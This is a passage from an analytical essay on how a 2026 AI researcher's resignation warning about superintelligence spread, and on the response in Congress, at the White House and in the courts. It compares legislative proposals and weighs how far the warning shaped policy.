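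According to paddo, this resignation differed from earlier ones because of how colleagues responded. The companies had stayed silent when earlier researchers resigned, but this time Hubinger, Marks and others agreed in public, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a *preference cascade*, in which people reveal what they already thought once they see others doing so. That doesn't describe Hubinger, who had never hidden his view. His reply also had about a quarter of the thread's views, so many people must have seen the resignation without it. The response was new in that a named manager attached a number to a colleague's accusation against his own employer. Insiders had already agreed in public before then, since Pachocki and some of Anthropic's co-founders had signed the July statement.

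An availability cascade is the explanation least flattering to the audience, and Lichtenberg notes that a trivial accident, such as which accounts shared a post first, can start one. The start here was not entirely accidental, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Sceptics took this as proof of a coordinated campaign, but to paddo it looked like an ordinary press embargo. The timing has no bearing on whether Coxon's colleagues shared his fears.

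In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert adds that fear sells. But Leike and Sharma could appeal to fear just as easily, so it cannot explain the jump on its own. The explanation must include something that changed between July and September. The best candidates are the single named resigner, Hubinger's number and luck, though one thread is not enough evidence to rank them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor. Its AI-generated entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) files the resignation as an AI incident or hazard. A researcher who later counted incidents in that database would be counting a warning as though it were a harm. Distortion could also make the warning seem less serious. A quotation in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the thread as "outlandish"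 circulated widely enough that paddo looked for its origin but could not find it.

### Alarm in Congress

Political anger about AI had previously centred on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By the afternoon of 9 September, legislators of both parties had voiced alarm about the thread. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

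Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had demanded urgent action by 11 September. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. One senior Democrat was unmoved, telling Solender anonymously that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. That is close to a panic reading, but there is no sign that distortion caused it. Solender's article quotes Coxon's sentence accurately, and the legislator thought Coxon was wrong.

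Members of Congress had proposals to consider. The next table compares the measures reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Solender, Newton, and Gold, 2026) and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) with what Coxon had written.

| Proposal | What it would do | How it relates to the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI temporarily and seek international agreements | Closest to Coxon's own suggestions |
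| Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune (draft) | In Cruz's words, address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" | Covers a narrower set of dangers |
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require a "kill switch" that a person can operate | Addresses loss of control, but not the race |
| Senator John Kennedy | Require a kill switch that companies control, not the government | Leaves the decision with the companies |
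| Representative Ro Khanna | Certify new models, make companies liable and create a federal agency | Addresses company conduct |

Only Sanders and Casar's proposal took up the pause, and they were already working on it before Coxon resigned. This is the pattern Kingdon described, in which people attach solutions they already have to whatever problem is getting attention. A warning about companies racing towards superintelligence became an argument for kill switches, liability and protection against biological weapons.

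The Klobuchar draft shows how easily people can overstate a warning's influence on policy. On 10 September, Gold's sources described an "in-the-works" bill whose text AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on. LaCasse (2026), writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, cited the same report but described the bill as largely motivated by the resignation. The thread may well have hurried the senators along, but unless the drafting was remarkably fast, it cannot have motivated a draft that was circulating within two days.

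### The accord and the blocked bill

Companies were also asking for rules. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". Amodei published an essay on 12 September arguing that companies should pace their work, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed. He agreed about the danger, but his essay says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

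A week after Lehane's post, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut". They reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

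That same day President Trump hosted Amodei, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and others at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The commitment lists specific steps and suggests that it "may make sense" to turn them into law over time. Asked why anyone should trust the industry to regulate itself, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

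The accord accepted that AI development needs safeguards, which is more than Vance had offered in Paris. But it relied on each company's promise to look after its own technology, the arrangement Coxon had complained about. In his account, each company sees the danger but continues because it expects the others to, so such promises do not remove the reason to race. Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no particular legislation.

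On the Senate floor that day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards for AI developers and examine new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects, and Cruz objected.

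Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, and he did not call the warnings hype or panic. He objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Republicans had made the same arguments about preemption and rivalry in 2025, well before Coxon was publicly known. As with Newsom's veto, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, but none of them depends on a shortened version of the warning.

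Some Republicans wanted to go further. On the day of the accord, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on 10 September, published an article calling for mandatory testing of models before release.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Coxon had hoped for agreements between American companies to pace their work. Competition law is an obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may violate it. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

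The subscribers treated public statements about danger as evidence that companies had colluded against customers, whereas critics who allege regulatory capture worry about harm to smaller rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

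The suit is a ripple effect in the framework's sense, one that burdens people who give warnings. It could make executives more guarded in what they say about slowing down, which would lead to more of the softening Coxon complained about. Whether it has done so is unknown.

### Was there a policy window?

Lehane was right that people were paying attention, and the thread added to that, but attention to a problem is only one of Kingdon's three streams. Congress had plenty of proposals but had not agreed on one, and the politics were unfavourable because Trump and Johnson did not want binding rules. Before the resignation, Semafor had quoted a supporter of an AI deal who thought one could pass if Trump endorsed it and pushed for it. Trump instead backed a voluntary accord.

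Congress also had very little time to pass the law Coxon asked for. On 21 July, Duball (2026), also writing for the privacy association, counted 33 remaining days that year on which both chambers would meet. By 11 September, the House had four meeting days left before the election, to be followed by a six-week recess.

Company interests also divided the supporters of regulation. According to a Punchbowl report relayed by the financial news service Newsquawk, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had come close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company's warnings are a poor guide to the legislation it will accept, because it can agree that AI might kill everyone and still fight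 over the terms of a bill.

A perfectly reported warning would have faced the same obstacles, so it is hard to blame distortion for the lack of a statute. The headlines got Coxon's job wrong and muddled the date, but legislators could read the thread themselves in a few minutes, and the bill that Cruz stopped did not rely on any of the mistakes. The case that the thread's reach helped bring about the accord is stronger, but the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Washington, and the White House had other reasons to gather the industry's leaders before an election.

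No one can know how Congress would have responded to the attack if it had never seen the thread. Coxon's case is also well known because his warning spread, so it is weak evidence about the typical warning, which goes unnoticed. Three months is a short time to judge a political response. The European Union took more than four years to adopt the labelling rules that five governments demanded in 1999, and Britain, which already had a climate law, took eight months to act on the IPCC's report.

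In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children also did best as themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and those backed by the industry did poorly. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

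The change in party control is also likely to make the thread's influence harder to judge. Solender reported in September that many Democrats already planned to take up AI in 2027 if they won, and that Lieu had privately pitched a select committee on AI to the party's House leaders. If Congress passes an AI law next year, its supporters will probably credit the thread. A good first check of that claim would be to compare the law with the Klobuchar draft as it stood on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned.
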